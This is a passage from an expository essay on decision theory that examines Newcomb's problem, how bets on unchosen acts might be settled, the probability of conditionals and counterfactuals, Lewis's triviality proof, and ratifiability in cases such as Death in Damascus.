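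The method would still fail if all the traders started with the same prior, such as 20 per cent for the logical hypothesis. The market needs evidence that is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other, and the Newcomb game never produces any. Srinivasan and colleagues measure how informative a trader's evidence is by a number δ, which is zero if the evidence has the same probabilities whichever answer is true. The table uses their formula to give the number of independent signals the reference trader needs for an earlier trader to expect a final report within one percentage point of that trader's own belief. It assumes that no piece of evidence has a probability below 10 per cent.

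| Informativeness of each signal (δ) | Signals needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 538 |
| 0.001 | About 5,400 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

At zero, honest traders would repeat the 20 per cent they started with. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that their market has other equilibria, in which everyone repeats an arbitrary number. They consider these less plausible because a trader who never improves on the previous report earns nothing, whereas honest traders with real evidence earn something. In the Newcomb game, honest traders would also earn nothing. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes another self-resolving market. It builds on the one case in which it describes a market's success as virtually guaranteed, when the experts already share a probability and believe that they do. The final price then equals that probability, but the organiser could have learned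 it by asking any one of the experts.

Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest placing any trusted people at the end of the market. For a question about the weight of a box, the organiser must trust them to report honestly and take sensible account of earlier reports. For the claim on two-boxing, the organiser would also have to decide whether to trust physical or logical traders, and that decision would determine *v*. Brown and McCormick suggest that a market might be settled only if its last few prices are close together. If the two groups reported honestly, the price would swing between 10 and 90 per cent and the claim would stay unsettled. The organiser could then return everyone's stakes, which would turn the counterfactual bet back into a conditional one.

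## What a bet on a conditional is worth when its antecedent is false

To settle a claim on two-boxing after the agent has one-boxed, the parties need a value for an "if" sentence whose first part is false. In "if you spin the coin, it will land heads", the antecedent is "you spin the coin" and the consequent is "it will land heads". If you spin the coin, how it lands settles a bet on the sentence. Logicians and philosophers of language have argued for decades about the case where nobody spins it. Their theories can serve as settlement rules, and in the Newcomb game the unchosen two-boxing is worth $1 under some of them and $11 under others.

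### A number for the void case

De Finetti held that a conditional with a false antecedent is neither true nor false. Frank Ramsey took a similar view in 1929. He thought that two people arguing about whether q will happen if p does are each working out how confident to be in q, supposing p is true. He wrote that their answers become "void" if p is false, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*.

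Later writers assigned a value to the void case, in which the antecedent is false. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) treats a conditional with antecedent A and consequent C as a quantity that is worth 1 if A and C are both true, 0 if A is true and C is false, and P(C|A) if A is false. For a fair coin, a $1 claim on "if you spin it, it will land heads" then pays $1 for heads, nothing for tails, and 50 cents if nobody spins the coin. Vann McGee (1989), Richard Jeffrey (1991), and Stalnaker and Jeffrey (1994) made related proposals.

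In *Compound conditionals as random quantities and Boolean algebras*, Flaminio, Gilio and colleagues (2022) state the rule for any quantity, including a payoff in dollars. The bettor pays z, the conditional expectation of the payoff given the antecedent, then receives the payoff if the antecedent is true or gets z back if it is false. When the antecedent is two-boxing in the Newcomb game, z is $1, so the bet pays $1 whatever the agent does.

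Nobody can sensibly put two different prices on such a contract. Suppose somebody buys a conditional bet on team A for 60 cents and sells an identical one for 50. If there is no draw, the payoffs cancel and the person loses 10 cents. If there is a draw, both stakes are returned and the person loses nothing. This counts as a certain loss under de Finetti's test for consistent prices, which covers only the cases in which the bet takes effect.

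The test applies even to an act the agent is certain not to perform. In Garrabrant's example, the rich trader's price of about 0 fails the test because the bet would pay 1 if it took effect. The trader still loses no money.

The void value equals a refund only for a bettor who paid the conditional expectation. *Probabilistic inferences from conjoined to iterated conditionals* (2017) defines the quantity as what one receives in a conditional bet after agreeing to pay that price. If the agent one-boxes, a buyer who paid $4 for the claim on two-boxing gets $4 back under a refund but only $1 under the void-value rule. A buyer who paid 50 cents breaks even under a refund and gains 50 cents under the void-value rule.

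Under this rule, therefore, traders lose money on bad prices even when the agent does not perform the act, whereas a refund would return their stakes. But the contract must specify whose conditional expectation sets the payment. If it uses the market's own price, a trader rich enough to hold that price at an absurd level also controls the payment.

### Lewis's triviality proof

Trading would be simpler if the conditional were an ordinary proposition, true or false in every case, whose probability always equalled P(C|A). A share in it would pay $1 or nothing, and its price would be P(C|A). Stalnaker proposed a candidate in the late 1960s, on which "if A then C" is true if C is true in the closest possible world where A is true, meaning the one most similar to the actual world.

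Sanfilippo and colleagues show with a small example that the probability of Stalnaker's conditional "if A, then C" need not equal the conditional probability of C given A. Suppose there are four equally likely worlds, one for each combination of A or not-A with C or not-C. The conditional probability of C given A is 1/2. If the world with A and C is the closest A-world to both not-A worlds, Stalnaker's conditional is true in three of the four worlds, so its probability is 3/4. If the world with A and not-C is the closest to both, the conditional is true only in the world with A and C, so its probability is 1/4.

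David Lewis proved in 1976 that no other candidate would do better, except in trivial cases. He assumed that the probability of the conditional, written A → C, equals P(C|A) both now and after the person learns whether C is true. He also assumed that "A and C" and "A and not-C" both have probabilities above zero.

1. The probability of any proposition is an average of its probability given C and its probability given not-C, so P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not-C) × P(not-C).
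2. Somebody who learns C is certain of C, and so is certain of C given A. By the assumption, A → C now has probability 1.
3. Somebody who learns not-C gives C no probability given A. By the assumption, A → C now has probability 0.
4. Putting these values into the first line gives P(A → C) = P(C).
5. By the assumption, P(A → C) is also P(C|A). Therefore P(C|A) = P(C).

The result is absurd, because it means that A is never evidence for or against C. In the football match, team A has a 45 per cent chance of winning and a 60 per cent chance given that there is no draw, but the proof would make these two figures equal.

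A trader could profit from the mismatch. Suppose a share in "if there is no draw, team A wins" costs 60 cents today, and its price will go to $1 when people learn that team A won or to zero when they learn that it didn't. The trader sells this conditional share for 60 cents and spends 45 cents on an ordinary share that pays $1 if team A wins. If team A wins, that $1 covers buying back the conditional share. If team A doesn't win, buying it back costs nothing. The trader keeps 15 cents in both cases.

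De Finetti's conditional bet avoids this loss. After someone learns only that team A did not win, the chance of a draw is 0.25/0.55, or 5 in 11, and a draw would return the holder's 60 cents. The bet is therefore worth about 27 cents, whereas the proof's third step requires a price of zero. Averaging $1 and 27 cents with weights of 45 and 55 per cent gives 60 cents, the original price. This works because the refund is fixed at the original price, whereas the price of a share in the supposed proposition depends entirely on the new beliefs.

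Schwarz's *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* explains the drawbacks of treating conditionals as quantities, as three-valued theories do. The proof does not apply to these theories because the "probabilities" they give to conditionals break the ordinary rules that it uses. The theories also have trouble with conjunctions of conditionals. Suppose "X and Y" is true only when X and Y are both true. Then no sentence of the form "if A then C, and if not-A then D" can be true, though many plainly are, because one of its antecedents is always false and these theories don't count a conditional with a false antecedent as true.

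Fitelson's *How to model the probabilities of conditionals* (2019) instead defends the link between conditionals and conditional probability. He argues that Lewis's objection depends on an implausibly strong view of what makes a constraint on beliefs a rational requirement, a view Lewis later abandoned in other contexts.

### Repricing the claim when the box opens

Lewis's proof does not apply directly to a perfect predictor, because two-boxers would never find the big box full. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time and p is 1/2. The big box is full half the time, but two-boxers find it full only one time in ten, so the conditional expectation of two-boxing is $2, as in the reruns described earlier.

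Suppose someone opens the box and announces its contents before anyone learns which act the agent chose. The conditional expectation of two-boxing moves to $11 if the box is full and to $1 if it is empty. Each happens half the time, so the average is $6. A claim whose price always matched the conditional expectation would cost $2 before the announcement and $6 on average afterwards.

A trader could buy this claim for $2 and sell short ten $1 shares in "the box is full" for 50 cents each, taking in $3 overall. If the box is full, the claim is worth $11 and the trader owes $10. If it is empty, the claim is worth $1 and the trader owes nothing. The trader makes $4 in both cases.

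The $6 is also the value of two-boxing under the physical hypothesis. Lewis's proof replaces the probability of C given A with the unconditional probability of C, as a causal decision theorist does when valuing two-boxing. The evidential figure of $2 can be the price of a proposition only if that price stops matching the conditional expectation at some point, for example when the box opens.

Demski told a commenter that he had been fond of the idea that a conditional's probability is a conditional probability, but that the proof seemed to have refuted it. He added that his parallel idea for counterfactuals might be mistaken too. An equality that has to hold only at the moment of choice is safer, because the proof also needs the equality to hold after the news arrives.

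Robert Williams published a version of the proof for counterfactuals in 2012. It starts from the view that one's confidence in "if A had happened, C would have" should equal the chance of C given A, or one's best estimate of that chance. Once it is settled whether C is true, the chance of C given A becomes 1 or 0. If the counterfactual's probability today is the average of its later probabilities, it must equal the unconditional chance of C, and the same collapse follows. *Tenable conditionals* describes two responses to such results. One denies that conditional sentences have truth conditions. The other explains supposition in terms of conditionals, whereas the usual theories do the reverse.

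Another weakness of the quantity view concerns what people learn after the choice. According to *Multidimensional possible-world semantics for conditionals*, the theories of Jeffrey and Stalnaker wrongly imply that the probability of a conditional is independent of any proposition inconsistent with its antecedent. In the Newcomb game with the fallible predictor, the claim on two-boxing would pay $2 whenever the agent one-boxes, whether the big box turned out to hold $10 or nothing.

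### Morgenbesser's coin and the missed plane

An example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser suggests that later facts do matter. Someone offers you a bet that a fair coin will land heads, and nothing determines the result in advance. You decline, and the coin lands heads. The other person says that if you had bet, you would have won. You have to agree, since your bet would not have affected the toss. Yet before the toss, the probability of winning given that you bet was only 1/2.

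Bradley (2021), in *Probabilities of Counterfactuals*, uses the coin to argue against theories that rely only on earlier probabilities. One theory relies on the conditional belief a person held before the antecedent was settled. Another relies on the person's present estimate of what the objective chance was at that time. Seeing the coin land heads is no evidence that it was biased, so this estimate also stays at 1/2.

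Perhaps people are wrong to agree. They may be treating the coin as if hidden conditions had determined the result, when the result of a truly random toss is no evidence of how the coin would have landed in other circumstances. Dorothy Edgington replied that this view would justify magical thinking. On that view, someone who wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets could say, "If I hadn't rubbed my rabbit's foot, I would have lost", and would very probably be right.

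Edgington discusses an example of her own in *Counterfactuals* (2008). Her car breaks down on the way to the airport, and she remarks that if she had caught her plane, she would be halfway to Paris. The mechanic, who has just heard on the radio that the plane crashed, tells her that she would be dead. Nobody could reasonably have expected the crash, because a rare chance event caused it, but the mechanic seems to be right.

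She proposes going back to a time when the antecedent, A, could still have come true and finding the chance of C given A and the later facts that make a difference to C but do not causally depend on A. The crash and the coin landing heads are both such facts. She also explains why people would want to use hindsight this way. A friend who is surprised to see her can reason that she must have missed the plane, because if she had caught it, she would be dead.

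The restriction to causally independent facts is hard to get right. Hájek (2014), in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*, imagines that the plane crashed because it was overloaded. Another passenger would have made it heavier still, so the crash is not independent of whether she boarded, but she would surely have died if she had. Bradley shows how dropping the restriction can go wrong. An investor makes a fortune from housing, while ostrich futures do badly. If we could hold his fortune fixed, it would follow that he would also have made a fortune by investing in ostrich futures.

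In the Newcomb game, the contents of the big box affect the payoff but do not causally depend on the act. By Edgington's standard, one should therefore hold them fixed, so an agent who one-boxed and found $10 would have received $11 by two-boxing. This case needs less hindsight than the plane crash, because the predictor filled the box before the agent chose, and the agent only learned its contents later.

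A one-boxer can accept the verdict about the coin and still resist this conclusion. The coin lands heads equally often whether or not you bet, so the toss is both causally and statistically independent of your choice. The predictor's forecast is causally independent of your choice but strongly correlated with it. Morgenbesser's example shows that later information can change the value of a counterfactual, but it does not show what to hold fixed when an act is correlated with something it doesn't affect.

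The coin also bears on Demski's suggestion that everyday counterfactuals are conditional probabilities from an earlier or an outside point of view. From the earlier point of view, the probability of winning the bet is 1/2, so a speaker who agrees that you would have won must be using the point of view of an outsider who has seen the coin land. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing would have brought $11 if this outsider may also look inside the big box, and $1 if not.

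### Two ways of supposing

Bradley connects these disagreements to two ways of supposing that something is true. We can suppose it evidentially, by treating it as new evidence, or interventionally, by treating it as if something outside the normal course of events had made it true.

His main example is Jim, a shrewd investor who rarely loses money. You think ostrich futures are a bubble and that Jim will avoid them. If you learned that he was investing in them, you would conclude that you had been wrong about the bubble, so you accept "if Jim does invest, he will make a packet". But you also accept "if Jim were to invest, he would make a loss", because here you imagine him investing in the market as you believe it to be, and you give up the idea that he is well informed.

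The Newcomb game has the same structure, with the predictor's forecast in place of the state of the market. Before the choice, if we suppose two-boxing evidentially, we conclude that the big box is empty and the payoff is $1. If we suppose it interventionally, the probability that the big box is full stays at p, so the expected payoff is $6 when p is 1/2.

The difference between indicative and counterfactual conditionals can disappear once you know the facts. If ostrich futures have done badly, you will think that Jim lost money if he did invest in them and that he would have lost money if he had. Suppose that the predictor is fallible and that you have seen $10 in the big box. If you then suppose, as a matter of fact, that the agent took both boxes, you should conclude that the predictor made a mistake and that the agent received $11. You get the evidential answer of $1 only if you make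 the supposition before you look inside.

Bradley's own theory relies on an imaginary Expert who reasons faultlessly and knows everything that can be known at the time. A person's confidence in a counterfactual should equal the conditional probability they expect the Expert to have. After Morgenbesser's coin lands heads, the Expert gives probability 1 to winning given a bet. In the Newcomb game with a fallible predictor, the Expert would know what the big box contains even before the choice, and would value two-boxing at $11 if the box is full and $1 if it is empty. Someone who thinks the two equally likely expects the Expert's valuation to be $6 on average, which is the causal figure.

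If the predictor is perfect, an Expert who sees that the box is full and supposes that the agent two-boxes must give up either the assumption that the box is full or the assumption that the predictor is accurate, just as the parties to the bet must. Greater knowledge does not settle which one to give up, because Bradley's Expert has no direct knowledge of counterfactuals and must infer them from other facts.

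Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* discusses a similar conflict in an example from Frank Jackson. Two people stand on a tall building with no safety net below. One says, "If you were to jump, you would die." The other, who has no wish to die, replies that if they were to jump, there would be a net below. Gallow thinks neither says anything false, because the first speaker holds the missing net fixed and the second holds the absence of a death wish fixed. Jackson thought the second speaker had confused two kinds of conditional. The second speaker reasons from a different act back to a different earlier event, as does the seller who offers $1 for two-boxing.

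Causal counterfactuals, as Gallow defines them, hold fixed whatever the antecedent does not influence, but this rule can be hard to apply. Gallow adapts an example from Arif Ahmed in which an agent is certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and that the universe began in a particular state. The agent can choose between two bets. The first pays $10 if the universe began in that state and nothing otherwise. The second pays $1 if it did and $11 if it did not. The first bet looks like the obvious choice.

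With deterministic laws, however, the agent could have chosen differently only if the universe had begun differently or something had broken the laws. If the initial state would have been different, then an agent who wins $10 would have won $11 with the other bet, and causal decision theory recommends the bet that actually pays $1. Gallow avoids this by rejecting a standard rule for drawing conclusions from several counterfactuals at once, so that both the laws and the initial state can stay fixed. The parties to a bet on the Newcomb game can avoid the problem more easily by naming the contents of the box in the contract.

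### What counts as a fair bet

Edgington does not think counterfactuals are true or false. Suppose 90 per cent of the red balls in a bag have a black spot, and nobody picks a red ball. It seems 90 per cent likely that if a red ball had been picked, it would have had a spot. But on Lewis's account, a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. In some of those worlds, the ball picked has no spot, so the counterfactual is certainly false and a bet on its truth would pay nothing.

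Hájek objects that if a counterfactual has no truth value, nothing determines who wins a bet on it. Edgington might reply that people can make a conditional bet instead. But suppose you know that nobody tossed a certain die at noon. You may be 5/6 confident that it would have landed higher than 1, yet you value the conditional bet at zero because you know it is off. Only a hypothetical version of you, who does not yet know whether anyone will toss the die, would pay a price of 5/6. Hájek doubts that this connects probability to betting closely enough, but he leaves the question open.

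Zhang (2024), in *On the Dutch Book Method for Conditionals*, takes a more permissive approach, on which a bet needs only a rule for how much the seller pays the buyer in each case, and the rule need not mention truth. Zhang proved that when the list of possible settlements is finite, a person's prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when some assignment of probabilities to the settlements makes the price of every bet equal to its average payment. Different rules therefore support different probabilities for the same sentence.

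Zhang asks how likely it is that either a fair die will land on 2 if it lands on a prime number, or it will land on 1 if it does not. Philosophers have given three answers, each corresponding to a different payment rule for a bet that pays $1 if the die lands on 1 or 2. The probability is 1/3 if the bet pays nothing for the other four numbers, 5/9 if it pays a third of a dollar, and 1 if it pays the full dollar. The last answer sounds strange, but there is an argument for it. Someone who learns that the number is even knows that it is 2 if it is prime, and someone who learns that it is odd knows that it is 1 if it is not prime, so one of the two conditionals is certain either way.

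A variation on another of Zhang's examples, which involves two urns, shows the parallel with the Newcomb game. One urn contains eight red balls and two blue ones, all plain. The other contains two red balls and eight blue ones, all spotted. Somebody picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a ball from it. How likely is it that if the ball is red, it is plain? Eight of the ten red balls are plain, so the conditional probability is 80 per cent. But each urn is equally likely, and a red ball is certain to be plain if it comes from the first and spotted if it comes from the second, which suggests 50 per cent. *Adams Thesis and the Local Interpretation of Conditionals* motivates this kind of answer with an imagined expert who knows which container is in use.

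In the Newcomb game, the full and empty boxes take the place of the urns. With the 90 per cent predictor and p at 1/2, the two ways of settling a claim on two-boxing are as follows:

| Result | Probability | Pays the conditional expectation if the agent one-boxes | Pays according to the contents of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes, box full | 45% | $2 | $11 |
| Agent one-boxes, box empty | 5% | $2 | $1 |
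| Agent two-boxes, box full | 5% | $11 | $11 |
| Agent two-boxes, box empty | 45% | $1 | $1 |
| Average payment | | $2 | $6 |

A price of $2 is safe under the first rule and a price of $6 under the second, but using either price under the other rule allows a Dutch book. If the contents of the box settle the claim, a trader who buys it for $2 can lock in a profit of $4 with the hedge described earlier. If the claim pays $2 whenever the agent one-boxes, a trader who sells it for $6 can spend $2 on ordinary shares that cover every possible payment, and again keep $4. A Dutch book can therefore show that a price does not fit a settlement rule, but Zhang's theorem gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

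## The causal defence of judging the unchosen act by later beliefs

Zhang's theorem allows the buyer and seller to pick any settlement rule, but causal decision theorists have a reason to prefer one based on the contents of the box. Since the choice cannot change those contents, an agent who one-boxes and finds $10 has learned what the box contained all along. On this view, the later beliefs, which value two-boxing at $11, should set the payoff because they rest on more information than the earlier ones.

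### The advice of a better-informed friend

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, turns this thought into an argument for two-boxing, using the same sums of $1 and $10. His agent, Mary, faces a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time, so her conditional expectations are $9 for one-boxing and $2 for two-boxing. She types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone reads her instruction. Arntzenius assumes she does not fully trust her memory of what she typed, so she still gives both acts some probability. If she sees $10 in the big box, she values one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $11. If she sees that it is empty, the values are $0 and $1. An evidential decision theorist in Mary's position prefers one-boxing at first but knows she will soon prefer two-boxing, whatever she sees.

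Arntzenius thinks a rational person cannot be in this position. He proposes that if only new evidence will change a person's mind, the value they give an act today should equal the average of the values they expect to give it later. To support this, he imagines a friend who shares your beliefs and tastes but also knows something you don't. The friend can't tell you what it is but can advise you how to act, and surely you should take the advice. Your future self is in the same position as the friend. Kment describes a similar argument in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* and traces it to Nozick's original paper.

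When p is 1/2, the later prices of $11 and $1 average $6. This is the physical hypothesis's price for two-boxing, so that price passes the test, while the evidential value of $2 fails.

A one-boxer can reply that this friend's advice is of little use. The friend looks into the box but would say "take both" whatever is there, so the advice gives no information about the contents, and people who follow such advice usually get $1.

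### Ratifiable acts

Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, suggested in 1983 that agents should test a choice by the beliefs they would hold after making it. The agent imagines having finally decided on an act, uses the beliefs it would then have to evaluate every available act, and checks whether the chosen act still ranks highest. Jeffrey called an act that passes this test ratifiable.

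Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives a causal version of the test. To value an act B after a decision to do A, one multiplies the payoff of B in each possible state by the probability of that state given the decision to do A, and adds up the results. A is ratifiable if no alternative gets a higher total than A does. In the Newcomb game, the states are a full and an empty big box:

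| | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding to one-box | $10 | $11 |
| After deciding to two-box | $0 | $1 |

Only two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent who decides to one-box becomes sure that the big box is full and wishes it were taking both, while one who decides to two-box expects the big box to be empty and is glad of the extra dollar. After the choice, the prices of the open claims move to these same four values, so Demski's market pays traders according to the beliefs that the ratifiability test uses.

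The conditional expectations of $10 and $1 also appear in the table, but in different rows. Joyce regards comparing them as the basic mistake in evidential decision theory. The theory values each act as if the agent were certain to perform it, so at least one of the two figures relies on beliefs the agent does not have. Two-boxing is a dollar better in every row.

However, the test cannot settle the dispute between the two hypotheses, because it takes the agent's counterfactual beliefs as given. If the agent believes the logical hypothesis, both rows of the table contain $10 and $1, so only one-boxing is ratifiable.

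Jeffrey's own evidential version, which used conditional probabilities, depends on what the predictor foresees. Suppose the agent decides to one-box but grabs both boxes at the last moment. If the predictor foresaw the decision, the big box is full and the agent gets $11. If the predictor foresaw the act, the big box is empty and the agent gets $1. One-boxing is therefore ratifiable on the evidential version when the predictor is a perfect predictor of acts.

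Jeffrey and Ellery Eells hoped that deliberation would lead evidential agents to two-box. They argued that once an agent knows its own final beliefs and desires, the act provides no further evidence about the box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why this can fail. In a model by Brian Skyrms, the evidence from the act fades only as the agent becomes sure what it will do, so an agent that leans towards one-boxing can settle at a point where it is still likely to one-box. Huttegger offers other models in which deliberation does lead to two-boxing, and finds that evidential and causal decision theory still conflict only when the agent expects to carry out its choices imperfectly.

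### Death in Damascus

In some problems, no act is ratifiable. The best-known example comes from Gibbard and Harper's 1978 paper. A traveller in the desert can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city is written in an appointment book. Death completed the book weeks ago, but the book's predictions of the traveller's movements are almost perfectly accurate. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0.

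| | Value of Damascus | Value of Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| After deciding on Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| After deciding on Aleppo | 10 | 0 |

Whichever city the traveller chooses, the other then looks better. If people bet on the unchosen journey and later beliefs settled the bet, it would always pay 10. Under this rule, every traveller would count as having chosen wrongly, and the rule would not help them choose.

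The timing of the beliefs now affects what the traveller should do. In Fusco's example, the traveller starts with a probability of 0.6 that the book lists Damascus, so going to Damascus is worth 4 and going to Aleppo is worth 6. But setting out for Aleppo is evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so the value of going there falls as the traveller becomes more likely to do it. In Newcomb's problem, the values also change as the agent decides, but two-boxing stays a dollar ahead. Joyce suggests that concentrating on Newcomb's problem led causal decision theorists to speak as if only an agent's initial probabilities mattered.

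### Beliefs before, during and after deliberation

Skyrms modelled deliberation as a loop. The agent calculates the value of each act from its current beliefs, then raises the probability of acts worth more than it currently expects to get and lowers the probability of acts worth less. Since its inclinations are evidence about the prediction, it then updates its beliefs about the state of the world and calculates again. The loop stops when another round would change nothing.

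One of the update rules multiplies the probability of each act by its value and divides the result by the average value. For the traveller, the average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6, or 4.8. The probability of going to Aleppo therefore rises from 0.4 to 0.4 × 6/4.8, which is 0.5. Both cities are now worth 5, so the loop stops.

In the Newcomb game, an agent that starts with p at 1/2 values the acts at $5 and $6, an average of $5.50. One round lowers p to about 0.45, and the next lowers it to about 0.41. As p continues towards zero, the agent settles on two-boxing, and its estimate of what it will earn falls from $5.50 towards $1.

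| Beliefs used | Newcomb game: one-boxing and two-boxing | Death in Damascus: Damascus and Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Before deliberation | $5 and $6 | 4 and 6 |
| At the end of deliberation | $0 and $1 | 5 and 5 |
| After the choice | $0 and $1, having two-boxed | 10 and 0, having gone to Aleppo |

Joyce recommends acting on the beliefs one holds at the end of deliberation. He compares someone who acts earlier to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one lying face down, even though looking has no downside. An agent's own inclinations are likewise evidence that the agent can check without any downside before acting.

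His main example adapts a case from Andy Egan. You can shoot a tyrant, but one person in five has a brain lesion that makes them more willing to shoot and certain to miss. Hitting the tyrant is worth 10, missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. If you put the chance that you have the lesion at 20 per cent, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. But noticing that you favour shooting raises your estimate of that chance. You stop deliberating when your estimate reaches 25 per cent, because shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0.

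Joyce says that at that point you may do either, even though you will regret your choice as soon as you make it. Arntzenius thinks a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision. He therefore proposes, while admitting that it is odd, that decision theory should apply only to the agent's state of mind at the end of deliberation, such as the traveller's even split between the cities, and not to acts. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases the proposal depends on a mistaken calculation of expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

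Joyce also separates two questions that Bunthut's challenge conflates. The first is how to value an act at a given time, which Joyce does using the beliefs held at that time. The second is when those values are a good enough basis for acting. A causal decision theorist can therefore say that two-boxing is worth $11 once the agent has one-boxed, without claiming that the agent should have chosen using beliefs it did not yet have.

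The opposite of Death in Damascus is a problem in which every act is ratifiable. In an example of Fusco's, a predictor leaves money in whichever town she expects you to visit, $10 if it is Hoboken and $15 if it is Secaucus. If you are 75 per cent sure that you will go to Hoboken, the expected value of going there is $7.50, and that of going to Secaucus is $3.75. Skyrms's loop then makes you more and more confident that you will go to Hoboken, where you collect $10 and conclude that Secaucus would have brought nothing. Fusco would also let you go to Secaucus, since by the time you arrive you will be sure that it was the better choice. Either trip is therefore the better one by the beliefs you hold after making it, although Secaucus pays $5 more.

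### A predictor who rewards experiments

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* reports Eisenstat's defence of the agent that relies on the physical hypothesis and one-boxes only as an experiment. He once held that its beliefs were perfectly reasonable. The agent may think that the predictor puts $10 in the big box because it foresees an experiment, and would leave the box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. Every payoff fits this theory, because experiments earn $10 and the agent never one-boxes for any other reason. The agent cannot test the theory either, because one-boxing to test it would be another experiment.

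Demski agreed that nobody could learn the truth from experience in such a world, but he did not think this justified a learning rule that protects the physical hypothesis for ever. An agent should be able to learn that $10 is more than $5 by taking the $10 a few times. The same suspicion would hinder this, because the agent could always suppose that the $10 is there only when it is experimenting.

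Wrongly distrusting the experiments also costs more than wrongly trusting them, and is harder to detect. An agent that trusts its experiments and starts to one-box for the money in Eisenstat's world finds the big box empty. It loses the dollar it would have made by two-boxing, but has evidence that something is wrong. An agent that wrongly suspects the predictor of rewarding only experiments gives up $9 in every ordinary round and never finds out. This favours Demski's position, though it does not show that a rule which learns quickly in the Newcomb game would behave well in Eisenstat's world, where later experiments would pay $10 again and might tempt the agent to one-box again. Demski left open whether such a rule would go wrong there and how much that would matter. Eisenstat eventually gave up the permissive theory because he accepted Demski's Dutch book argument against it.

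### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers earn $10 a round and two-boxers earn $1, and both sides can predict this. If money is all that matters, it seems strange to call the poorer group rational. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the two groups had different opportunities. The one-boxers all faced a full box and could have had $11 by taking both boxes, while the two-boxers all faced an empty one and would have had nothing if they had taken only that box.

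Arntzenius adds an example in which the evidential agent ends up poorer. Mary bets repeatedly on baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and expects the Yankees to win 90 per cent of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, betting on the Red Sox gets her $2 instead of $1, and if she hears that she will lose, it loses her $1 instead of $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses 70 cents a game on average. A causal decision theorist who ignores the announcements always bets on the Yankees and gains 70 cents a game on average.

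But the evidential bettor can give the same answer as the causal theorist. Red Sox bettors make more than Yankees bettors among people told that they will win, and lose less among people told that they will lose. The Yankees bettors are richer because they are told nine times in ten that they will win. If the two-boxer's poverty is excused because he had different opportunities, Mary's should be excused because she heard different announcements.

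In another of Arntzenius's examples, both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1, and the predictor puts $10 in the big one only for people who will leave the dollar behind even when they can see what is in both boxes. Evidential and causal agents both take both boxes, so the big one is empty for them, and only people Arntzenius calls insane get the $10. He concludes that wealth is a poor test of rationality when someone is rewarding irrational behaviour. Demski's complaint is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it concerns what an agent can learn from playing the same game many times.

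### Betting on the past and on the laws of nature

Gallow adapted Ahmed's bets on the first state of the universe. Ahmed has also attacked the causal theory with bets in which holding the past fixed seems to lead to bad choices. In the version Kment discusses, an agent is certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything it does. It can raise its arm or keep it down. P is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws, guarantees that the arm stays down.

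| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

The agent cannot affect yesterday's events or the laws, and raising the arm pays $9 more whether P is true or false. The usual reading of causal decision theory therefore recommends raising it. But P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so anyone who raises it loses $1 and anyone who keeps it down wins $1. *Causal Decision Theory is false* argues that a bet with these payoffs refutes the theory.

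Later beliefs do not help here, because judging by them favours the act that loses money. Someone who raises an arm and loses $1 learns that P was false, and concludes that keeping it down would have cost $10. Raising the arm is therefore ratifiable. The case has the same structure as the Newcomb game, with a $9 advantage in place of the dollar in the small box, and no one ever loses the $10, just as no one in the Newcomb game ever receives $11.

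Adam Elga's *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022) proves a more general result. Suppose you are confident in a deterministic theory of physics and face two problems. In the first, you win a prize for raising your hand if the theory is true, or for keeping it down if the theory is false. Raising it seems the obvious choice. The second has the structure of Newcomb's problem. Let H be the claim that the past was of a kind that leads you, under the theory's laws, to raise your hand. You receive a large sum if H is true, whatever you do, and a small extra sum if you keep your hand down, so a two-boxer keeps it down.

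Elga showed that no single way of supposing an act supports both choices. The proof assumes that supposing an act gives no probability to combinations that the theory rules out. As Fusco sets it out, it amounts to this:

1. Suppose you raise your hand. If the theory is true, H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as the theory.
2. Suppose you keep it down. The theory and H cannot both be true, so H is at most as probable as the theory's being false.
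3. To prefer raising your hand in the first problem, you must think the theory more probable, supposing you raise it, than its falsity, supposing you don't.
4. H is therefore more probable on the supposition that you raise your hand. If the large sum is big enough compared with the small one, you should raise it in the second problem too, which corresponds to one-boxing.

For example, say the sums are $10 and $1, and you give the theory a probability of 90 per cent whichever act you suppose. H then has a probability of at least 90 per cent if you raise your hand and at most 10 per cent if you keep it down, so raising it is worth at least $9 and keeping it down at most $2. These limits equal Mary's conditional expectations with a 90 per cent predictor, so a method of supposition that suits bets on the laws leads to the evidential answer in Newcomb's problem.

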